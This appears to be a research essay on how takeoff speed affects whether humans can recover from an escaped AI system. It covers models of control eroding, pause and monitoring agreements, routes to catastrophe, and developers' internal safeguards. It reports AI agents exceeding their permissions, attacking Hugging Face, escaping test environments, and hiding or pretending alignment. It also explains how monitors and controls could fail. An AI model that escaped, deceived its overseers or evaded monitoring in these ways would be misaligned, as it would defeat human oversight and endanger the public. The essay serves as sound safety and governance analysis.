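EleutherAI says its model's dynamics do not depend on takeoff speed. The model measures time in doublings of AI labour, so a faster takeoff would compress the same events into fewer months. This is true only if repair speeds up as much as AI development does. EleutherAI sets the repair rate by dividing the time AI labour takes to double, five months, by the time developers take to halve a known kind of misbehaviour. Scores in five of Anthropic's reports on its models suggest that halving takes about four months.

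If repair time stays at four months and nothing else changes, the speed of growth has a large effect on the outcome. Putting a ten-month doubling time into EleutherAI's equations lowers the final share of uncooperative labour from 25 to about 15 per cent. With a doubling time of two and a half months, the share never settles and uncooperative labour takes over completely. AI might speed up repair as well, but people may still have to decide what counts as a problem and check whether a fix has worked. As with an escape, the outcome depends on how long the response takes compared with how long capability takes to double.

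Slowing down would not be enough by itself. In EleutherAI's central case, bringing the uncooperative share below 10 per cent would require developers to repair known problems about six times as fast, or to do about three times as much monitoring relative to their effort on AI development. Even extremely fast repair could not bring the share below about 8 per cent, because developers can only repair problems they have detected.

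The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- It treats all present misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself in later systems. If only a tenth of it does, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5 per cent.
- It holds leakage constant. More capable systems with broader aims might leak more, while a breakthrough in alignment would make them leak less.
- Nobody in the model responds to bad news by moving money or people from capability research to safety.
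- Uncooperative systems avoid detection but never attack the cooperative ones or try to take them over, so the model is least reliable when the uncooperative share is large.
- Repair never falls on cooperative systems by mistake.

Some of the omissions bias the result upward and others downward, and the 25 per cent figure is too sensitive to its inputs to use as a forecast. If leakage were half the estimate, the share would stay below 10 per cent. The model is more useful for showing that control can erode without any escape. Its uncooperative labour is part of the company's ordinary research, like the sabotage of successors that Stix and colleagues fear, so a response window may never open.

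### Proposals to slow development

Several proposals would slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei argues that slower gains in capability could give researchers an extra year or two for alignment, testing and research into how models work internally. Gan reports that Amodei also thinks today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, the early months of a slowdown would be more useful.

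The AI Futures Project's *How to Pace the US Frontier* (2026) lists four options:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models and use all their computers to serve customers.
- **Compute floors.** Companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research.
- **A lag.** Companies may use only older models for AI research, for example ones from nine months earlier.
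- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors check that each company's existential risk stays below a limit, for example 1 per cent a month.

Gan compares versions of these rules, each set to delay progress by up to a year. He adds a pause in which the research computers move to safety work. The table shows the change in percentage points for the probability of catastrophe, which is 75 per cent at full speed.

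| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −15.3 |
| Pause with more safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 |
| Pause with all computers serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 |
| Lag on research models | −6.8 | +12.1 |

A year of delay can remove most of the risk or increase it, depending on when it happens. The two best rules move computers into safety research early, when AI is still fairly safe. The ceiling and the lag cause most of their delay late in the takeoff, so AI spends the extra months at its most dangerous levels. A ceiling lowers the monthly risk but can raise the total risk if it adds enough of those months. Gan uses one way of obeying the ceiling, and a company could do better by starting its safety work before the ceiling forced it to. Whether a government can promise both a ceiling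 and a limit on delay depends on how productive safety research is, which the government does not know.

So far, companies have agreed on safety controls but not on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model of competing companies, the accord leaves each company with as much to gain from speeding up as before. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

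Slowing down can raise the risk if a foreign rival does not slow down too. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, either of which can cause a global catastrophe. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader adopts Gan's risk ceiling while the other country continues at full speed, the probability rises to 97 per cent, because the follower draws level while both have highly capable systems. Slowing down early and doing more safety research still helps in the model, where compute floors of 5 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety lower the probability to 41 per cent.

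### Growing computing power during a pause

If both countries pause, neither gives up its position. In Gan's model, a 24-month joint pause with continued safety research lowers the probability of global catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish the takeoff can end the danger from both countries. If it cannot, and the other country also finishes, the probability is 79 per cent even with the pause.

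The two countries would also have to trust each other or monitor each other's research. Gan asks how much time one country would have to respond if the other secretly broke the agreement. If the follower cheats from the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap with a leader that has stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The gap stays the same while both countries honor the pause, but both keep adding chips, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts 12 months into the pause, and only 5.7 if it starts after 24 months. Inspectors who took ten months to discover the cheating would therefore be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

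As this window shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, monitoring becomes too expensive for an agreement to hold after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8. At the original cost, it could hold until month 25.5 if the countries also verified that both were doing the same safety research. Countries with more equal computing power would have less time, because the follower would depend less on copying. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, would have to last much longer than any of these periods.

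The dates are illustrations, and Gan says no evidence guides some of the assumptions behind them about what the countries value. When he replaces his milder assumptions about catastrophe with the risks in the 75 per cent scenario, an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, restarting the race would be too dangerous to be a credible threat against cheating. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in his calibration a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still finish the takeoff first. The shrinking catch-up time is a firmer result than the dates because it follows from growing computing power and doesn't depend on what the countries value.

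A pause could shorten the response window for an escaped system in the same way. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, a rogue deployment using 1 per cent of it two years into the pause would have 16 times as much computing power as one using 1 per cent at the start. On Gan's assumption that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, its secret research would be four times as fast. A pause that also stopped companies from adding chips would avoid this, but in Gan's models computing power keeps growing whatever the rule.

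## Can something other than speed decide the outcome?

Whether people can recover from an AI system's escape seems to depend on more than takeoff speed. A system could improve very quickly and still lack the access it needs to do great harm. People could also lose control of AI that improves slowly, because they have come to depend on it or because nobody noticed an escape.

### From intelligence to catastrophic harm

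Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out conditions under which a superintelligent system would quickly cause a catastrophe. By "quickly" he means within minutes to a couple of weeks. Intelligence (I), in his terms, is how good a system is at picking the hypotheses that experiments will confirm. Knowledge (K) is the established facts it can draw on, and control (C) is the range of actions it can take with its permissions, tools and physical access. Together they give the system its competence, the ability to produce large effects reliably:

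competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

Without control, all three terms are zero, so even a perfect reasoner has no effect on the world. A system with enough control can do great harm by following known instructions. It may not need to understand much, just as a leader of ordinary ability can do the same after inheriting an autocratic state. Luuk uses the formula to keep track of these possibilities, not as a numerical law.

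In condensed form, a fast catastrophe follows if five things happen:

1. A superintelligent system comes into existence.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or acquires it quickly.
3. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
4. The knowledge and control make it competent to cause one.
5. It quickly uses that competence to do harm.

Luuk describes three routes through these conditions. In a "disaster waiting to happen", the means of catastrophe already exist, and the system only has to get past whatever authorisation protects them. On the digital route, it can do all the damage through computers and learn by rapid trial and error. On the physical route, it has to invent something new, such as a weapon, and wait for experiments to show whether its ideas work.

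Luuk thinks the chain is most likely to fail at the physical route, where he argues that a superintelligent system would face the same delays as human researchers. In drug research, making a new molecule takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Theory can run far ahead of experiment, as when physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk compares the system's position to that of Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity without the results that later physicists drew on.

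### How much intelligence speeds up discovery

Luuk tests the argument with a simulation in which an agent looks for useful hypotheses among many useless ones. The agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that are useful,

chance that a test succeeds = β + (1 − β) × r

He sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the ordinary agent's tests succeed 19 per cent of the time and the superintelligent agent's succeed 91 per cent of the time, so the superintelligent agent makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful hypotheses become.

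The length of each test has a larger effect. An agent that always chose correctly needed 9.4 units of time to finish its discoveries in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long. Adding compulsory authorisation delays at ten important points in the digital setting cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8.

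We can't infer much about real scientists from the factor of nine, because it follows from setting β at 0.1 for the ordinary agent. If β were 0.009, the limit would be 100. The simulated agents test one hypothesis at a time, and intelligence does not help them design better tests. A better scientist might design one experiment that answers ten questions. Luuk points out that running experiments in parallel doesn't remove the delay when each discovery depends on the last. But a system that needs only two or three new results might not have to wait long. He calls the simulation an illustration, not an empirical model of AI systems.

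### Where the chain could break

Slow physical experiments give people more time to respond and could well prevent a catastrophe from happening within two weeks, but an escaped system may have longer than that. OpenAI took 58 days to shut down its agents after they first reached the internet. A system that spent six months developing a weapon would miss Luuk's deadline and still succeed if nobody found it until the seventh month.

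AI research can run almost entirely on computers, so AI capability could grow very quickly while a misaligned system still had no means of doing catastrophic physical damage. If its developer found and stopped it during that period, the failure would be recoverable despite the fast takeoff.

The step from knowledge to control seems to be a weaker barrier, at least on computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July gained administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks" that compromise systems before people can respond, and notes that many organisations struggle with even basic security. Luuk accepts that digital harm is the main exception to his argument. He recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring several people or a physical key to approve a critical action.

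A system might trick people into giving it control, but fooling one employee would not be enough if a second person had to confirm the request through a separate channel. A more serious objection is that every complex system may contain a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent attacker would find it. Luuk concedes that, if so, restricting control would be futile and alignment would be the only protection left. He replies that the attacker would also need the access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do both depends on how the particular system is built. Commercial pressure weakens his reply, because approvals slow down the agents companies pay for.

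Luuk treats a system as competent as soon as it has enough knowledge and control. The July agents show why this may not hold, since they controlled dozens of machines but built an elaborate plan around a check that did not exist. They also did not meet the last condition, because they were not trying to cause a catastrophe. Luuk leaves that condition to alignment research and assumes for his argument that the system wants to do harm.

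### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

His chain is enough for a fast catastrophe, but he says catastrophes could also happen by accident or more slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He imagined progress like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead during or after that revolution would probably have let one country conquer the rest of the world. At those higher speeds, he argued, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

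Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 120 secret ideas. If its rivals discover ten ideas a month, they need a year to catch up, but if they discover 100 a month, they need about five weeks. Faster progress reduces both the lead a company needs and the lead it has, and if both shrink by the same factor, speed doesn't affect whether the lead is long enough.

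The same correction applies to an escaped system with a 90-day lead. If capability doubles every 120 days, that lead is three quarters of a doubling, or a factor of 1.7. If the lead comes from better methods worth three quarters of a doubling, then cutting the doubling time to ten days shortens it to 7.5 days and leaves the factor at 1.7. The factor of 512 in the earlier table applies only if the lead stays at 90 days. That could happen if people set its length, for example if a company always takes three months to test a model before letting outside defenders use it.

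Kokotajlo still thinks that a slow takeoff could give one company a decisive advantage. He thinks that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Spying and leaks may not speed up as much as AI research does, which would make ideas easier to hoard. He imagines AI systems taking over a company and then using it to capture the government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", so the company would not have to defeat a government in war.

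A country would also have to protect itself from retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says that reducing the expected harm to an acceptable level would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. A lead of a few months is therefore less likely to be decisive for a country. An escaped AI system has no cities to lose, so nuclear deterrence might restrain it much less.

### Losing control through dependence

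People could lose control slowly without any single AI system getting ahead. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes how AI could become very good at meeting measurable goals while the things people care about get worse. For example, an automated police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would get richer for a while and disagree about whether anything was wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind.

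Some of these systems might also seek influence, and would behave well as long as doing so gained them more. Christiano expects a breakdown during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, in which a few automated systems fail, their failures disrupt others, and society has become too dependent on automation to recover. The influence-seeking systems then have no reason to keep cooperating. If people had been good at fixing small failures, they might have had no medium-sized ones to warn them. Christiano calls fast takeoff a risk factor, but he is worried even if the process takes several years.

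On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave a more basic reason why people might be unable to reverse course. If people delegate most of the world's work to 100 billion AIs, almost every worker will be an AI that does not want the change undone.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy and government even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI replaces workers, people lose both their income and their bargaining power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to shape its policies. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business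 to competitors that don't. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI outbids them for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could stop it. People go on strike, elect new governments and organise against technologies they dislike. They also act on what they expect, as customers do in a bank run, so a social upheaval could begin well before AI reaches the feared level. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example of an institution pushing back, but it followed attacks with identifiable victims, and gradual disempowerment might not produce such a clear event. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to influence culture and make it harder for people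 to coordinate. Jedlička's objection makes the slow route less certain but doesn't rule it out.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegating authority to AI permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic way of taking it back. Responding faster to escapes would do little to prevent that loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead suggests managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's economic needs are still met.

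### A hidden system that waits

An escape can also become irreversible when capabilities grow slowly, if nobody detects it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a misaligned system might pretend to share its developers' aims, and that by the time people discover the deception, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised other systems. A system can copy itself without becoming more capable, and each additional copy makes it less likely that defenders will find them all.

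Slow growth gives defenders more time to catch a waiting system if it makes mistakes, but helps much less if it hides very well. A system with a 0.1 per cent chance of being discovered each day would have a nearly even chance of staying hidden for two years. The outcome also depends on whether the system keeps up with AI progress. An escaped copy would fall behind newer models, but it could download open ones and use them as tools.

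### Dangerous knowledge without a rogue system

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that people focus too much on whether AI systems will go rogue. In his view, the danger comes from the technology's power, whoever wields it. Superintelligent AI might reveal a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Bostrom's name for the possibility that such recipes exist is the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nielsen gives the example of a doomsday cult asking an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Developers can train their models to refuse, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

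If Nielsen is right, defenders could stop every escaped system and still fail to prevent a catastrophe, because switching off a system would not erase a recipe it had already published. He also argues that alignment research can increase the danger, because it makes AI products more attractive and so speeds up their development. In a postscript, he says he does not dismiss rogue systems but denies that the danger depends on them.

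Speed still matters in his argument. He accepts that people usually deal with the problems of new technologies as they arise, and expects this to work for AI in the short term. This approach fails if dangerous capabilities arrive faster than institutions can adapt. For an engineered virus, though, the relevant response time is that of vaccine makers and public health agencies, and incident responders at an AI company have little influence on it. Luuk's bottlenecks would also slow the cult, since it would still need a laboratory and materials.

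### Speed compared with the other variables

At least five other variables affect whether an escape is recoverable, and takeoff speed changes some of them.

| Variable | Why it matters | Likely effect of faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at the moment of escape | Defenders may already be unable to stop the system | Less time to test each new level |
| How widely people hold comparable AI | Defenders can match the system, but other attackers gain too | Uncertain, because leads in ideas shrink but people may still release models slowly |
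| Whether attack or defence has the advantage | It changes how capable a system defenders can stop | Depends on which side adopts AI faster |
| Dependence on AI | People become unwilling or unable to shut it down | Less time for dependence to build up |
| What the system wants | A system with modest aims may not resist | No clear effect |

These variables can conflict when more people gain access to AI. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) finds, in a model, that releasing AI for anyone to download can narrow the gap between the strongest and weakest users while raising total risk, because attackers gain capability along with defenders.

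The balance between attack and defence is just as hard to predict. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it depends on whether AI cuts costs faster for attackers or defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding software flaws help both sides, and cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

The formula for the response window shows how these variables combine with speed. With the escaped system's lead written as a factor of capability instead of a number of days, it becomes

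response window = d × log₂(margin ÷ starting advantage)

The starting advantage is how many times more capable the escaped system is than the defenders' best AI, and the margin is the largest advantage they can overcome. If the margin is four and the system starts with an advantage of eight, defenders are too late no matter how long the doubling time is. If the advantage is two, they have one doubling time to act, which could be ten days or four months. Whether defenders have any time to act therefore depends on the starting advantage and the margin, while the doubling time affects only how much they have. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to control them, arguing that the gap may be safe even while it grows, or already too large even if it stays constant.

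The claim about speed therefore holds in fewer cases than originally stated. If an escaped system starts within the defenders' reach, keeps improving and resists being stopped, faster growth leaves them less time to stop it. Speed can also determine whether they have any time to act at all when fixed delays, such as three months of testing, keep their own AI behind. Speed matters much less if the system does not improve or resist, and slow growth gives no protection against a system that is already out of reach.

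### A slower takeoff that ends worse

Even this narrower claim assumes that the margin is the same in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. Suppose the margin starts at eight and halves every 12 months as hospitals, power companies and police become unable to operate without AI. A system escapes after three doublings of AI capability, with four times the capability of the AI that defenders trust. The defenders need 20 days to stop it.

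| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 1 month | 8 months |
| Time before the escape | 3 months | 24 months |
| Defenders' margin | 6.7 | 2 |
| Escaped system's advantage | 4 | 4 |
| Response window | 22.5 days | None |

Defenders stop the system with two and a half days to spare in the fast takeoff, but in the slow one they are too late from the start because their society can no longer tolerate the measures that would have worked.

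The result depends on how quickly dependence builds up. Christiano expects less widespread use of AI in a faster takeoff, which supports the assumption that dependence takes time. But if the margin halved only every 36 months, it would still be about five when the system escaped in the slow takeoff, and defenders would have 80 days, compared with 27.5 in the fast takeoff. They could also raise the margin by using the two years before the escape to install manual shut-offs in power stations and keep hospitals able to run without AI.

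## How should expected takeoff speed change investment in internal safeguards?

The faster a takeoff developers expect, the more it is worth spending to prevent an escape, and the earlier they have to start. The yearly risk of permanently losing control of an escaped system is roughly

risk = p × q

where p is the chance that a system escapes and q is the chance that nobody can undo the escape. Faster growth probably raises q. It can also make safeguards obsolete sooner, and it leaves less time to build them.

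### How much prevention is worth

In an invented example, p is 2 per cent a year, and q is 1 per cent in a slow takeoff and 40 per cent in a fast one. AI systems exceeded their limits in 2026 far more often than 2 per cent a year would imply, so p counts only escapes by systems that resist capture.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an escape in a year (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that nobody can undo it (q) | 1% | 40% |
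| Risk in a year | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Risk averted by halving p | 0.01 points | 0.4 points |
| Risk averted by cutting p by a tenth | 0.002 points | 0.08 points |

Halving p averts 40 times as much risk in the fast takeoff as in the slow one. If rapid growth outdates the safeguards so that they cut p by only a tenth, they still avert 0.08 percentage points of risk in the fast takeoff, eight times what halving p averts in the slow one. They would be worth less in the fast takeoff only if they cut p by less than an eightieth there while still halving it in the slow one.

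Comparing by year exaggerates the difference, because a slow takeoff lasts longer. If a slow takeoff lasts three years and a fast one six months, halving p throughout averts 0.03 points in the slow takeoff and 0.2 in the fast one, so the ratio falls from 40 to about seven.

Even the slow case can justify a lot of spending. If a permanent loss of control would cost the world $100 trillion, averting 0.01 percentage points of risk is worth $10 billion a year, and averting 0.4 percentage points is worth $400 billion. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. To the owners of a company worth $1 trillion, those reductions are worth $100 million and $4 billion. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little at either speed, which is one argument for requiring safeguards by law.

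### Prevention or response

Plans for responding to an escape lower q rather than p. Halving either averts the same amount of risk, so a developer should invest in whichever it can halve more cheaply. In a slow takeoff that may well be q, because responders have weeks or months to act, and training and clearer responsibilities could correct the causes of OpenAI's slow response in July. In a fast takeoff, much of the delay would come from decisions by governments and cloud companies, which a developer can do little to speed up. A developer that expects a fast takeoff should put more money into prevention and into response measures that need no new decision, such as an automatic shutdown.

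Lowering either p or q reduces the benefit of lowering the other. Halving p in the fast takeoff averts 0.4 points, but halving q afterwards averts only another 0.2, because there are fewer escapes left to respond to. Some safeguards lower both. Monitoring can stop an attempt in progress and speeds up detection if the attempt succeeds. Securing a model's weights may barely lower p if the system can still misuse the company's own computers, but it lowers q by keeping the system on computers the developer can switch off.

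### Starting before the takeoff

Many safeguards take longer to build than a fast takeoff would last. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) estimates that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A developer that started preparing only when the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff began would therefore finish most of them after it had ended.

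In Gan's scenario of an 18-month takeoff, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. If a safeguard takes two years to build, a developer would have to start nine months before the takeoff to have it ready for those months. If every stage of the takeoff took twice as long, the developer could start six months into the takeoff.

Developers also have to design safeguards for the systems they will have when the safeguards are finished. A monitoring system designed for today's agents might take 180 days to build and work until agents are four times as capable. If capability doubles every 120 days, the monitor becomes obsolete on day 240, after 60 days of use. If capability doubles every 30 days, it becomes obsolete on day 60, 120 days before it is finished. A developer expecting the faster rate would have to design for agents 64 times as capable as today's, or rely more on protections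 that stay effective longer as capability grows, such as disconnecting research computers from the internet.

After a two-day workshop with 20 participants from industry, universities, civil society and government, Clymer and colleagues proposed two thresholds as deadlines for having safeguards ready. A company crosses Threshold One when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, and should be able to detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power.

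OpenAI may already be close to that threshold, since the median member of its research staff said they would give up 40 per cent of their team to keep the agents. The answer only roughly matches the definition because it concerned one team over three months. Clymer and colleagues also projected that agents might complete tasks that take a full working week by early 2027, and METR's November estimates already put the best models at about that level. If the two-year estimate is right, developers that began preparing when the paper came out in 2025 will not finish until 2027.

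Threshold Two is the point at which agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By then, developers should be promptly telling their governments about new catastrophic risks, and should have security strong enough to stop insiders, well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the software. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold, because rapid improvement through software alone may be impossible.

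### Deciding without knowing the speed

A fast takeoff can dominate the decision even if it is unlikely. In the example, halving p averts 0.4 points if growth is fast and 0.01 if it is slow, so the fast case contributes more than half of the expected benefit once its probability exceeds about 2.4 per cent. If fast growth makes the safeguards outdated, so that they avert only 0.08 points, the threshold rises to 11 per cent.

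Davidson and Houlden estimate a 20 per cent probability that ten years of AI progress will happen in one year. If the fast case has that probability, the safeguards avert an average of 0.088 points when they work fully and 0.024 points when rapid growth makes them obsolete.

The result is sensitive to the invented values of q. Some systems may be out of reach from the start, so q might be 10 per cent in a slow takeoff instead of 1 per cent. Halving p would then avert 0.1 points in the slow case, and the fast case would account for most of the benefit only if it were more than 20 per cent likely. But the higher q also makes the safeguards more valuable overall, so uncertainty about the slow case is not a reason to spend less on them.

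Waiting for better evidence makes sense for measures that a developer can introduce in days, such as restricting what agents may do or pausing a training run, but much less sense for measures that take years. If a developer waited a year for clear evidence of a fast takeoff and then began a two-year security programme, it would finish after three years, long after an 18-month takeoff had ended.

Mistakenly expecting a fast takeoff also wastes less if the spending is useful at either speed. Better weight security, for example, would still protect a company from ordinary theft in a slow takeoff. A year-long pause based on the same mistake would lose more.

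### Limits on both risk and delay

Governments that want to slow AI development have to choose rules before they know how much safety research will achieve. Gan asks when a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk of irreversibly losing control below a set limit and to have AI reach each level of capability by a set date, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake.

In his scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and may fall at most 12 months behind, so a developer has 30 months. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94 per cent chance of losing control within a month. Whether the two promises are compatible follows in three steps:

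1. The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. If a developer puts all its computers into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. Diminishing returns limit the gain, since 20 times the usual computing power speeds up the research only 2.7 times.
3. The halvings therefore take at least 17.2 months.

That fits within 30 months, but the 2.9 months depend on Gan's assumption about the productivity of safety research, which has not been measured. If the research were half as productive, the halvings would take 34 months and no rule could satisfy both promises. The promises are compatible only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 57 per cent, of what Gan assumes. That minimum would be higher if some computers were used to develop AI, because the calculation leaves none for it.

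Gan also gives a plan that would work if the research were at least 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. The developer works only on safety for the first 12 months. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At 69 per cent productivity, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. But customers get no service until month 30, so they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If productivity is between 57 and 69 per cent of what he assumes, Gan does not know whether any plan would work.

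Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promise. If a government knew that the research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could end its safety-only phase after 7.5 months and then continue serving customers. The loss would be 4.1 per cent of five-year value, but the remaining risk would still be about 8 per cent because the developer would do less safety research.

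A slower takeoff lowers the minimum productivity required, but how much depends on what else changes. When Gan doubles the takeoff to 36 months, he also rescales the hazards, so the minimum falls only from 57 to 50 per cent. If the hazard of running each system and the ceiling stayed the same, the developer would have 48 months to do the same 17.2 months of work, and the minimum would fall to 36 per cent.

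The plan depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff, the plan would need research more productive than Gan assumes. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a government that adopted such a ceiling would also need to limit total risk.

### What internal safeguards do

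The AI systems that companies use internally often have fewer safeguards than the products they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Internal systems may also have permission to change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An internal system that escaped could therefore start with access that no customer's copy would have.

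Five kinds of safeguard address different parts of the problem, and fast growth weakens each in a different way.

| Safeguard | Function | Problem in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Keeps the model on the developer's computers | Strong protection takes years to build |
| Access limits | Restrict what each agent can read, change or start | Staff will want to loosen them as agents take on more work |
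| Monitoring | Detects misbehaviour and unauthorised use of computers | Agents may become better at hiding than monitors are at finding them |
| Staged internal use | Exposes problems while few people use the system | A newer model may arrive before the tests are finished |
| Outside review | Tests the developer's claims | Reviewers may finish assessing a model after its successor is in use |

Clymer and colleagues want monitoring to cover computing power used for training, experiments and large-scale inference, which would limit how fast a hidden group of agents could improve itself. A monitor that reliably caught any use above 1 per cent of a large cluster would hold secret research to the 180-day doubling time calculated earlier, rather than the 45 days possible with 10 per cent of the cluster.

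They also say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. In a fast takeoff, this rule would often delay research, because people would have to check work from far more systems, some of them working many times as fast as a human. Dropping the rule would avoid these delays, but a misaligned AI reviewer could then approve a misaligned successor.

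OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of staged use. OpenAI let a limited group of staff use a new model that could work on its own for long periods. The model was more persistent than earlier ones and sometimes acted without permission in ways the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI stopped the trial, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that checks a whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. In replays of situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor and then restored limited access.

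The trial caught problems early because few people had access and someone was watching. But each round of repairs and new tests took time. If capability doubled every ten days, a month-long round would allow three doublings, and the company would have to decide whether to delay its next model.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack came from agents being tested in another part of the company, where the internal trial's careful safeguards gave no protection.

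In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. According to Axios, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

A second pause began in September, after a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, OpenAI says a monitoring model caught the incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and covered both training the most advanced models and staff's use of them. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of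 their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, and it resumed training on 1 October without live internet access.

These pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of the current four-month doubling time, and were much shorter than the 12-month pauses in Gan's scenario. They gave engineers time to fix specific weaknesses, but were too short to test Gan's claim that a long period of safety research greatly lowers later danger.

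OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, also argues for a more permanent change, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A safety case for a training run addresses danger earlier than a pre-release test would, which matters because a model can escape during training.

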